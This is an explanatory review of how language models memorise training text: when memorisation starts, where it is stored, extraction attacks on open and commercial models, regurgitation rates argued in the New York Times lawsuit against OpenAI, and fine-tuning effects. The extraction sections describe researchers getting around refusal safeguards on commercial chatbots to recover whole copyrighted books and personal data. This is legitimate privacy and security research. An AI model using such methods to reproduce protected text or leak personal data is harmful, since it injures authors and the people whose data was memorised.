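Pythia starts memorising early in training. Eichin and colleagues found that the loss on passages the model would eventually memorise diverged from the loss on other passages within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, the correct token was the model's first choice at more than 80% of positions in these passages. The model's score on a basic grammar test levelled off at about the same time, so it was memorising passages while it was still learning basic grammar.

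In *Hubble*, when Wei and colleagues inserted passages only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When they inserted the passages only during the last quarter, it memorised more than when the copies were spread throughout. These results can be reconciled with Pythia's if a model retains early memories of a passage only while it keeps seeing that passage. Pythia's frequently repeated passages recurred until the end of training, while the early insertions in *Hubble* did not.

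In contrast, *Apertus* (2025), a report on open models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, describes a "potential primacy effect", in which book passages inserted during the first 9 trillion training tokens appear more strongly memorised than those inserted during the next 3 trillion. However, the developers trained both models with a modified loss designed to prevent memorisation, and neither model reproduced the inserted books even after 128 exposures. The effect may therefore not occur in ordinary training, and *Hubble*'s controlled comparison is the stronger evidence.

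### Where the text is stored

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Researchers disagree about which of these parts hold memorised text. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes one study that linked memorisation to an attention head in the lower layers, and another that reduced it by switching off attention in the highest layers.

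Eichin and colleagues found the strongest signs of memorisation in the lower layers, especially in the feed-forward blocks. Yet in models of up to 1 billion weights, they could stop the model reciting their sample passages by disabling a single attention head. One explanation is that the wording is stored elsewhere, and the head performs a step that all recitation needs, such as recognising the prompt.

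Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, instead switched off 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at once, after searching for heads the model could lose without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia text. In tests with 32-token prompts and continuations, the model then recited 473 training passages, down from 5,540, and its predictions on held-out Wikipedia text improved slightly. Removing 729 heads at random cut recitation even further but ruined the model's predictions.

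A search based on a different benchmark selected a different set of heads, and removing those also reduced recitation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention heads. This doesn't quite follow for GPT-2 XL, because the second set had 558 heads and must share at least 87 with the first. Those shared heads could include a small critical group.

Experiments of this kind also can't show that the text has gone, because a modest loss of confidence can make a model fail an exact-match test while most of the passage remains in the weights. After the removal, the margin between GPT-2 XL's most likely token and the second most likely fell by half on memorised text, but was still about twice as large as on other text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that sampling or longer prompts might still recover the passages.

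## How much training text do models give up, under attack and in ordinary use?

Researchers who set out to extract memorised text have recovered whole novels from language models. When experts in a copyright lawsuit searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for news articles, they found only a few short passages. These results are compatible because the extraction studies measure how much text a model can be made to reproduce, while the lawsuit search measured how much appeared in ordinary use.

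### From scattered passages to a whole novel

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) gave the first practical demonstration that an attack can recover training text. The researchers generated text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out 1,800 samples that it seemed to have memorised. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining regurgitation* that more than 600 of these matched the training data word for word, and that some contained people's contact details. Because the samples were chosen for signs of memorisation, the success rate of one in three doesn't apply to GPT-2's output as a whole.

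Chatbots are harder to test because their later training teaches them to answer a user instead of continuing a text. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT drop its conversational behaviour. Rijo reports that it then emitted training data at 150 times its normal rate. The researchers collected more than 10,000 different passages for about $200 in usage fees.

With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, a tester also controls how the model picks each token. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised some books about ten times as heavily as the team's earlier worst-case estimates. Most of their tests supplied the correct text before each short passage, so a high score did not prove that anyone could extract a whole book. They therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B a short extract from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and let it continue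 from its own output, using a search that follows several likely continuations at once. The model reproduced the whole novel almost word for word.

### Books from commercial models

A company that sells access to a model can train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text and can filter its output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether such safeguards prevent the extraction of books in *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them in copyright in the United States, from four commercial models. They gave a model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the real text.

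Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with the opening request. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

Short phrases can match a book by accident, so Ahmed and colleagues counted only long passages, in four steps:

1. A program finds the runs of words that the output and the book share, in the same order.
2. It joins neighbouring runs if the gap between them is at most two words and is about the same length in both texts. It then discards any run with fewer than 20 matching words.
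3. It joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, and discards any with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. It adds up the matching words that are left, ignoring the gaps, and divides the total by the number of words in the book.

In one passage of *Frankenstein*, small formatting differences split the match into six runs. The program joined them into a single passage with 141 matching words, which counted because it met the 100-word minimum.

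A hundred words is about 130 to 140 tokens, well over twice the usual 50-token minimum. The researchers set a high threshold because the companies do not publish their training data, so a match has to be long enough to rule out other explanations. They also tested a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and no model got past the opening request. The rule excludes some genuine extraction, such as passages that a model reproduces in the wrong order.

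The table shows the share of six books that the researchers recovered, calculated from the word counts in the paper's detailed results.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | not run |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
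| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | not run |

The paper's main text gives slightly higher figures for the first *Harry Potter* novel, at 95.8%, 76.8%, 70.3% and 4.0%. Claude reproduced four books almost completely, including two still in copyright. These results were exceptional, since 34 of the 45 runs recovered less than a tenth of a book.

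Even a small share of a book can be a lot of text. The 3.9% of *Harry Potter* extracted from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words. The longest near-verbatim passage in the experiment came from Gemini's version of the same novel and had 9,070 matching words. The longest exact passage that Nasr and colleagues had obtained from ChatGPT was slightly over 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words.

The *Harry Potter* run cost about $120 with Claude, $8.16 with Grok, $2.44 with Gemini and $1.37 with GPT-4.1. These prices exclude most of the cost of finding settings that work. Ahmed and colleagues spent $171 on all their Gemini runs for that novel, about 70 times the price of the one they reported. They acknowledge that there are easier ways to pirate a book, and the experiment is more useful as evidence of what the models have memorised.

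The large differences in the table can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorise, because the researchers chose different settings for each model and mostly reported the single run that recovered the most text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. The researchers extracted more when they started again from the opening sentence of each chapter, so its low score is partly due to its refusals.

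Llama 3.1 70B had memorised more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*, but Claude, Gemini and Grok reproduced almost none of it. The experiment can't show whether those three models had memorised less of the book.

How easily text can be extracted from a model may also matter in law. In November 2025 a Munich court held that ChatGPT's reproduction of song lyrics infringed copyright and that the model itself contained a copy of them. OpenAI is appealing. American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect them to treat a model as a copy only where extracting the work is straightforward. On that view, Gemini 2.5 Pro might contain a copy of *Harry Potter* because it continued the text on request, while GPT-4.1 might not because it took 5,179 attempts before it began to do so.

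### What ordinary users see

Most chatbot users are not trying to extract training text. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni and colleagues gave popular chatbots harmless tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and measured how much of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the web. The share reached 15% for some kinds of task, well above the share in human writing on the same tasks, and a few replies consisted entirely of text found online. Fifty characters is only eight to ten words, so much of this overlap was probably stock phrasing. The chatbots they tested are now two years old.

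A much larger body of evidence comes from the lawsuits against OpenAI by the *New York Times* and four other news plaintiffs. The court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excludes business, education and API customers.

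In September 2026, both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide central questions without a trial. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the company's expert searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation. It also lists the rates that the publishers' experts found in their own analyses.

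| Whose expert | Rate, as OpenAI reports it | Roughly one conversation in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 830,000 |
| *New York Times* and Daily News group | 0.00011% | 910,000 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 5 million |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 12.5 million |
| *The Intercept* | 0.000002% | 50 million |

A rate of one in 50 million can't come from a sample of 20 million, so *The Intercept*'s expert presumably searched a larger set. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the two sides' opening expert reports identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations, or about one in 1.6 million.

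The experts on both sides therefore agree that verbatim copies of these articles are very rare in the logs. Chance alone could put the count of 24 anywhere between about 15 and 36, but this hardly affects the conclusion. With so many users, a low rate can still produce many copies. At OpenAI's rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 of them.

Both sides also ran tests with their own prompts. OpenAI states that its expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. This suggests that merely asking about an article seldom makes the model reproduce its text. The test can't confirm the rate of one in 830,000 found in the logs, because at that rate a test of this size would almost certainly find nothing. The expert then used more than 9,400 prompts to try to make the model regurgitate 19 articles, and obtained 2.3% of their content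 on average.

The publishers' experts used far more prompts, over 250 million. OpenAI says they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each of those. If the articles are of similar length, that is at most about 0.1% of all the text. It could still involve many articles, because the *Times* alone is suing over about six million, and 2.6% of that is 156,000.

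### The dispute over the sample

The publishers argue that the 20 million conversations are not a fair sample. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the *Times* sued, and of continuing after the court ordered it to stop. They allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that ChatGPT's regurgitation of their work was "substantial and systematic".

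Replacing a tenth of a random sample would normally change a count of 24 by only two or three. The effect would be large only if the missing conversations were unusually likely to contain news text. The News Plaintiffs say they were, because the replacements left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web. A shortage of these conversations could matter a great deal for their copyright claims, but text fetched from the web is not evidence of memorisation. The effect of the wider deletions is harder to assess, since conversations that users deleted may differ from those they kept.

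The two sides answered each other's motions on 23 October 2026. In its brief, docket entry 2207, OpenAI repeats the figure of 24 in 20 million and accuses the publishers of confusing pretraining with web browsing, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers reply that OpenAI copied their articles whole and for the same purpose, delivering news to readers, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). That argument is about copying articles into the training data, so it does not depend on how often ChatGPT repeats them.

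The court may not settle the regurgitation rate soon. PPC Land reports that the publishers are delaying their own motion over OpenAI's outputs until the court rules on the alleged deletions. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reported on 11 November that Judge Stein had not yet decided whether the training was fair use.

### Why the rates differ so much

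Much of the gap between 24 in 20 million and 92% of a novel comes from the different denominators. The logs include requests for recipes, code and holiday plans, which lower the rate because a news article would hardly ever appear in those conversations. Ahmed and colleagues divided by the length of a book they were trying to extract.

The count also depends on how a match is defined. OpenAI's expert counted verbatim copies. In July 2025 the publishers had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of outputs in the sample contained information relevant to their claims, as OpenAI (2025) noted in a letter to the court. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations in 20 million, or 8 to 50 times the verbatim count. Relevance is a much looser test, and a relevant conversation need not contain any memorised text.

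Raising the minimum length can remove almost every match. According to OpenAI, the longest verbatim passages in the logs are 29 and 43 words. The shorter one falls below the 50-token minimum, which is about 37 words. Both fall far below the 100 words that Ahmed and colleagues required, so by their rule the logs would contain no extraction. Aerni and colleagues' 50-character minimum, by contrast, includes phrases that neither side in the lawsuit would count.

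The experts in the lawsuit also searched only for the publishers' own articles. Their count of 24 would exclude any song, software licence or novel chapter that ChatGPT recited, so it is not an estimate of all the regurgitation in the sample. Many of the articles are unlikely to come up in conversation, since two thirds of the *Times* articles date from before 1981, according to OpenAI. Some may not have been in the training data. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, but PPC Land reports OpenAI as saying that the publishers' experts contend only 6.3 million were used in training.

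Ahmed and colleagues, in contrast, mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised. Results varied widely even among famous books. Gemini reproduced 74% of the first *Harry Potter* novel and none of the fourth. Neither result is a good guide to typical news articles, which have far fewer copies on the web.

How much text a model reproduces also depends heavily on who is prompting it. The researchers pasted in the opening of a book and asked for the next page hundreds of times, which few users do. The logs are therefore better evidence of what ordinary users will see than the extraction experiments, which are more useful for judging what a determined person could obtain.

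Filters can also lower the measured rate. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for old articles and has other safeguards against regurgitation. It objects that the publishers' experts tested non-public models and settings that the consumer version of ChatGPT does not offer. The logs may eventually show how much the safeguards lower the rate. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million outputs from before it introduced a filter against regurgitation. These outputs and the original sample would add up to the 108 million conversations the experts searched, but OpenAI's September brief gives no separate rate for them.

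The consumer product is not always better protected. In an early trial, Ahmed and colleagues extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through the ChatGPT website, which they could not reliably do through OpenAI's developer interface.

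## How does fine-tuning make a model repeat its fine-tuning data?

The novels and news articles in the extraction tests came from pretraining data, a collection so large that a model sees most of its passages only once or a few times. A fine-tuning corpus is far smaller, and developers often train on all of it several times. For example, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett so that it would write like him (*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, 2023). Their corpus had about 3 million tokens, and they trained the model on it four times.

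### Why a small corpus is easy to memorise

An epoch is one pass through the training data. An extra epoch affects memorisation much as an extra copy of every passage would. After four epochs, the model has been trained four times on each of Dennett's paragraphs, and twenty times on a story that he retold in the same words in five essays.

These repetitions also come close together, so the model sees less other text between copies and is less likely to forget the passage. Billions of tokens can separate two copies of a passage in pretraining, but in the Dennett corpus the average gap was about 3 million tokens, all by the same author. Fine-tuning is also usually the last stage of training, so there is little or no later training to make the model forget the text.

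Storage is no obstacle either. At 3 bits per token, the corpus takes up 9 million bits. At the estimated capacity of 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights could hold 400 times as much.

A developer can get a rough idea of the risk from the training loss, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If a 50-token passage has an average loss of L per token, the model generates it after its prefix with probability

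P = e^(−50 × L)

| Average loss per token (nats) | Equivalent probability per token | Chance of the whole 50-token passage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | e⁻¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁵ |
| 1 | 37% | about 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 37% |

A fall in loss from 0.1 to 0.02 is barely visible on a training chart, but it makes a 50-token passage about 55 times more likely to appear. Averaging the loss over a whole corpus can also hide memorisation. If half the passages have a loss of 0.02 and the other half a loss of 3, the model would reproduce each passage in the first half in full 37% of the time. But the average loss would be 1.51, and a passage with that loss would almost never be reproduced in full.

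Under greedy decoding, the loss doesn't have to fall as far. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *How LoRA Remembers?* that a token with a probability above 0.5 is always the most likely token. Greedy decoding therefore reproduces a passage exactly if every token in it has a probability above 0.5, which means a loss below 0.69 at each token. Sampling would reproduce a 50-token passage only about once in 10¹⁵ tries if each token's probability were just above 0.5.

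A low average loss doesn't guarantee that a model can recall the text, because one wrong token can make everything after it wrong. Xu and colleagues found models with an average loss near zero that got almost none of the text right. In one set of experiments, a single difficult position accounted for 28% of the failures.

### Memorisation starts before the model is at its best

Developers usually decide when to stop fine-tuning by testing the model on held-out text. The loss on that text, called validation loss, falls while the model learns patterns that carry over to new documents and rises once it fits the training documents too closely. Stopping at that turning point would prevent memorisation if models memorised only after it.

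Models start repeating their fine-tuning data much sooner, according to *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (Slack and Al Moubayed, 2025). Slack and Al Moubayed fine-tuned eight open models, with 1.4 billion to 70 billion weights, on 11 datasets that included film reviews, news stories, medical abstracts and chatbot instructions. Each run used at most 5,000 samples and lasted up to eight epochs. After every epoch, they prompted the model with 12, 16 or 20 tokens from its fine-tuning samples and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 20 tokens exactly.

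Memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before the model reached its best validation loss or its best score on the task. Models stopped at their best validation loss had therefore already memorised a lot of text, especially if they were trained to follow instructions. Models stopped at their best task score had memorised less, but were worse at predicting held-out text. Someone fine-tuning on a single author has no obvious task score to use, so they would probably rely on validation loss and risk more memorisation.

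### A warning sign and a penalty

Slack and Al Moubayed looked for a signal that appears before a model can reproduce a sample in full. They counted how many of the four-, five- and six-token runs in the true continuation appeared anywhere in the model's output, in any order. A 20-token continuation contains 48 such runs. Samples that the model memorised in the next epoch mostly scored well above samples that it never memorised, and the gap was wider in larger models.

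They turned this score into a stopping rule, ending the fine-tuning when the average over the training samples passed 20%. They also tried adding a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ × Σ [max(0, p(g) − p₀(g) − τ)]²

The sum runs over n-grams g in the fine-tuning text. The fine-tuned model gives an n-gram the probability p(g), and the original model gives it p₀(g). The penalty is zero until p(g) exceeds p₀(g) by more than a margin τ, then grows with the square of the excess. λ controls the penalty's strength. The model can still learn the author's vocabulary and habits, but it is penalised for giving particular phrases a much higher probability than the original model did. The method requires running the original model alongside the one in training, which adds computation.

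The table gives the share of samples memorised, averaged over the question-answering, summarisation and instruction datasets.

| Model | No mitigation | Early stopping | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 12.2% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 16.0% | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.0% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.0% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 21.8% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.7% | 11.6% | 7.4% |

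Slack and Al Moubayed say that the penalty reduces memorisation by up to 40% compared with early stopping, and by 34% on average across all six models. Compared with no mitigation, the penalty removes about 70% of the memorisation and early stopping about 55%. The penalty left task scores about 5 points below the best achieved, and early stopping left them about 8 points below.

These percentages need careful interpretation because the test used 20-token continuations rather than the usual 50. At a loss of 0.1 per token, a model produces a 20-token run 14% of the time and a 50-token run 0.7% of the time. Short continuations are also easier to guess, and Cooper and colleagues argue that a match counts as memorisation only if similar unseen text rarely produces one. Slack and Al Moubayed did not report the same test on held-out samples, so some of the increase they saw may come from models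 learning the stock phrases of medical abstracts or news reports, which would also help them complete new documents. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute rates because the same test was used for every method.

### How many repetitions it takes

An email address or a telephone number is much harder to guess than the end of a news sentence. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted 800 of them, each between 1 and 50 times, into a set of about 83,000 examples and fine-tuned four small models on it for three epochs. They gave each model the text before the address or number and checked whether it supplied the rest.

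Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16% of the items with five copies in the fine-tuning data, 64% of those with ten and 95% of those with twenty. Google's Gemma 2 2B reproduced 88% of the items with ten copies. The newer Gemma 3 1B reproduced almost none of the items with ten copies and 62% of those with fifty. Fine-tuning ran for three epochs, so ten copies meant up to thirty exposures.

The groups contained different addresses and numbers, so Noor and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2 with the same 50 items at each number of copies. Recovery rose from zero at one copy to 36% at five and 90% at ten. The number of copies therefore caused the increase, and at these settings three exposures to a random string were not enough for the model to repeat it.

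An item's loss only moderately predicted whether the model would reveal it, scoring 0.69 where guessing would score 0.5. This fits what Xu and colleagues found about difficult tokens, and it means that a developer who wants to know whether a model will recite something has to try to make it do so.

A model fine-tuned on a single author's writings is most likely to repeat passages that recur in them, such as a biographical note at the end of every article or an essay that also appears as a book chapter. Removing duplicates before training would reduce this risk, though any remaining near-copies would still add to it.

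### Did the Dennett model repeat Dennett?

Schwitzgebel and colleagues put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to their model. For each question, they asked experts on Dennett's work to pick his answer from a set of five, of which the model had written the other four. The experts were right about half the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. When Schwitzgebel presented these results, some listeners suspected that the model was reciting its training text. If so, the model's answers that experts mistook for Dennett's were his own words.

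Schwitzgebel published the team's measurements of the overlap in a blog post, *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022). The plagiarism checker Turnitin found 5% similarity between the model's answers and its whole comparison collection, and marked no passage as similar to the fine-tuning corpus. A direct search for shared strings found five strings of seven or more words and sixteen of six words. The longest, "in my new book intuition pumps and other tools for thinking", had 11 words and was mostly a book title. The others were phrases like "there is no such thing as a", which any philosopher might use.

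So the answers contained almost no regurgitated text, even by a much looser standard than the usual 50 tokens. This is good evidence of how such a model answers questions but weak evidence of what it had memorised, because the team never prompted it with the opening of one of Dennett's paragraphs and sampled at a temperature of 0.7 instead of decoding greedily. A model can answer forty questions without copying and still complete a paragraph from *Consciousness Explained* when given the first half.

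One reader of the post asked how much Dennett's own ten answers overlapped with his earlier work. That would have been a useful baseline, since authors repeat themselves too. The source of any long match would also have been hard to trace, because GPT-3's pretraining data may have included Dennett's writing and, as Cooper explains, fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text it memorised earlier.

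### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. A cheaper and very common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the existing weights and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + α × B × A

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a scaling factor. The rank r is small, often 16. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and LoRA with rank 16 adjusts about 131,000.

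In 2022, before LoRA was the usual fine-tuning method, Mireshghallah and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with training only the model's final layer (its "head") and with training small modules inserted into the model. They found the most memorisation in the head-only models. Zeng and colleagues later found that models memorised much more when fine-tuned for summarisation or dialogue than for classification or translation.

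Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion weights for ten epochs on scientific papers from 2023, which GPT-2 could not have seen. They generated 1,000 samples from each model without giving it any of the papers' text, then used a plagiarism detector to compare the samples with the papers. When each paper appeared 20 times in the data, the rate of paraphrased plagiarism in the fully fine-tuned model passed 50%. With LoRA, it stayed near zero regardless of the model's size or the number of copies.

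Head-only training was also near zero, the opposite of the 2022 result. The two studies measured different things. Mireshghallah and colleagues mainly tested whether an attacker could tell that a document was in the training data, which is possible even if the model never recites the document. Wang and Li also trained the last two layers along with the head.

Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, used a more demanding test. They mixed real medical records into question-and-answer data, including ten copies of some records, and prompted the models with up to 500 tokens of a record to see if they produced the next 50. They mainly studied federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model without exchanging data. In that setting, LoRA reduced memorisation by a factor of up to ten, with little loss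 of accuracy, in models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. It also reduced memorisation in ordinary training on pooled data.

The models had completed fewer than 0.06% of the records before fine-tuning, so the matches afterwards were not guesses. Bossy and colleagues also tuned the learning rate for each model, whereas Wang and Li used one rate for every method, which may have left their LoRA models less thoroughly trained.

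Both studies found that LoRA memorises less than full fine-tuning, but only Wang and Li found near-zero rates. Bossy and colleagues found memorised records in every LoRA model. Noor and colleagues, who used LoRA throughout, recovered 95% of the items with twenty copies from Llama 3.2 1B. Wang and Li's rates were most likely so low because they gave the models no prefix. Their test could miss passages that a model reproduces only when given the right opening.

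Diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several steps, are a partial exception. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned two of them, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, on 10,000 documents. Given a 50-token prefix, LLaDA reproduced the next 50 tokens for 0.29% of passages after LoRA and 0.18% after full fine-tuning, and Dream showed the same pattern. For email addresses, however, LLaDA leaked about a quarter as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. The passage rates are tiny and the learning rates differed, so this result hardly overturns the earlier ones, but it does suggest that the training settings can matter as much as the method.

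Xu and colleagues measured how much text LoRA can store when memorising is the goal. They trained two models with 8 billion weights to recite long documents, random tokens and lists of phone numbers, varying the rank and the length of the text. The reduction in loss followed what they call the Parametric Memory Law:

reduction in loss = C × r^α × ℓ^(−β) + b

Here r is the rank, ℓ is the length of the text in tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to each model and type of text (α is not the scaling factor above). A higher rank stores more, and a longer text is harder to store. The formula explained over 98% of the variation in most tests. However, Xu and colleagues fitted it only to runs that ended with an average loss above 0.69, so it describes how a model approaches memorisation better than it predicts exact recall.

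Their results also show that a small adapter can memorise long texts. With ordinary training on these texts, Llama 3.1 8B got 27% of the tokens right at rank 1 and 95% at rank 16. LoRA models in the 2025 studies therefore probably memorised less because they were trained to fit the text less closely, not because the adapters lacked capacity. Training an adapter on one author's work until the loss is close to zero is likely to make the model recite that work.

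### Recovering post-training data from released models

Companies that release a chatbot have fine-tuned it too, on example conversations and problems that may have been expensive to collect. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this post-training data an outsider could recover in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They used open models whose post-training data is public so they could check the results. Their prompt contained only the formatting that opens a user's turn in a conversation. Developers introduce that formatting in post-training, so a model given nothing else tends to write something like a post-training example.

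Barbero and colleagues drew a million samples from OLMo 2 13B and compared them with the 939,000 examples used in its first stage of post-training. String matching, which compares spelling, found almost none close enough to count as copies, but an embedding model, which scores how similar two texts are in meaning, found many. In one case the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked solution but changed the incorrect answer options. The string-matching score was 0.70, below the usual cut-off of 0.9, and the embedding score was 0.99. They estimate that string matching misses at least nine tenths of what can be extracted.

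That estimate uses a broader definition of memorisation than the one used for books. A new question on a familiar template can score highly without being a copy, and the study has no matched set of unseen examples to show how often that happens. The distinction may not matter much to a company worried about competitors training on extracted data. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples. It scored about as well as the original on most benchmarks but was clearly worse at following precise instructions.

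Barbero and colleagues also found exact copies of questions used in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for correct answers. This is surprising because the reward doesn't depend on the wording of the question. In Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, the probability of some questions rose from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during this training. They don't have an explanation. Their method works only on models that users can run themselves, since a company that hosts its model controls the formatting.

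### Fine-tuning data in diffusion models

When prompted with a prefix to continue, diffusion models reveal much less of their fine-tuning data than left-to-right models do. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* compared one model of each kind, both with 1.1 billion weights and the same pretraining data, after one epoch of fine-tuning on the Enron emails. For 213 of 3,000 email addresses, the left-to-right model had at least a 50% chance of revealing the address within 10,000 tries. For the diffusion model, the number was 16. The paper also reports that LLaDA 8B revealed 9 addresses when it filled in all the masked tokens at once and 179 when it filled them in one at a time.

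A model that can use text on both sides of a gap reveals more of its fine-tuning data when prompted with both sides than with a prefix alone. When Wang and Asokan prompted LLaDA with the first and last 25 tokens of a passage instead of the first 50, it reproduced the missing text more than twice as often. They then considered an attacker who has a redacted copy of the fine-tuning data, for instance from a court-ordered release. When only the email addresses were missing, the fine-tuned LLaDA restored 40.5% of them, compared with 16.3% when it was given only the text before each address and 1.4% before fine-tuning.

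An ordinary model of similar size, Llama 2 7B, recovered 35.9% from the preceding text alone. It reached about 50% when the researchers sampled 16 candidates and kept the one that best fitted the following text. Much of the apparent safety of diffusion models therefore comes from the choice of test. Diffusion models can also leak data in a way that left-to-right models don't naturally allow. Given only a chatbot's reply from the fine-tuning data, LLaDA reconstructed the user's question word for word in 3.4% of cases.

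Further training on other material did not reliably remove what the models had learned. After Wang and Asokan trained the Enron version of LLaDA to follow instructions, it revealed fewer email addresses but about as many phone numbers as before.

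## Can fine-tuning bring back text memorised in pretraining?

Fine-tuning can make a model recite pretraining text that the fine-tuning data does not contain. For example, after researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on novels by Haruki Murakami, it wrote out more than 400 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*. Murakami's novels don't contain those words, so the model must have memorised them before fine-tuning.

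### Suppressed or erased

Chatbots recite much less of their pretraining data than the text-completing models they are made from. The fine-tuning that turns one into the other, called instruction tuning, may erase memorised text by overwriting the weights that hold it, or it may only suppress the text, leaving it in the weights but making the model less likely to continue a passage it sees. A standard extraction test gives a low score in both cases.

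Fine-tuning the chatbot again, on unrelated text, can help to show whether it has memorised passages that it doesn't normally reproduce. If the model then writes a passage that is too long to have been guessed and that appears in neither the new training data nor the prompt, the wording must already have been in the weights. If it doesn't, the text may still be there, because other fine-tuning data might have brought it out.

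Cooper describes an early example in which members of Nasr's team used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to weaken ChatGPT's chatbot behaviour. The altered model produced passages of at least 50 tokens, the usual minimum, from *New York Times* articles.

### Llama 3.1 before and after fine-tuning

In *Memorization* (2025), Ma, Domingo and colleagues compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B on nine books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly old books. They prompted each model with 500 tokens from a book and compared the next 30 tokens it generated with the book's actual text. Their main score, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. If each text has 30 distinct tokens and they share 20, the score is 20/40, or 0.5.

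The original model had a median score above 0.4 on five of the nine books, including a perfect score on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The instruction-tuned model scored close to noise on all nine. Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 500 or 1,000 samples from 43 other Gutenberg books. Its scores rose on the same five books, reaching about 0.9 on *Alice*, but did not improve on the other four. Two of those four were obscure, and the other two were added to Project Gutenberg after the model's training cutoff.

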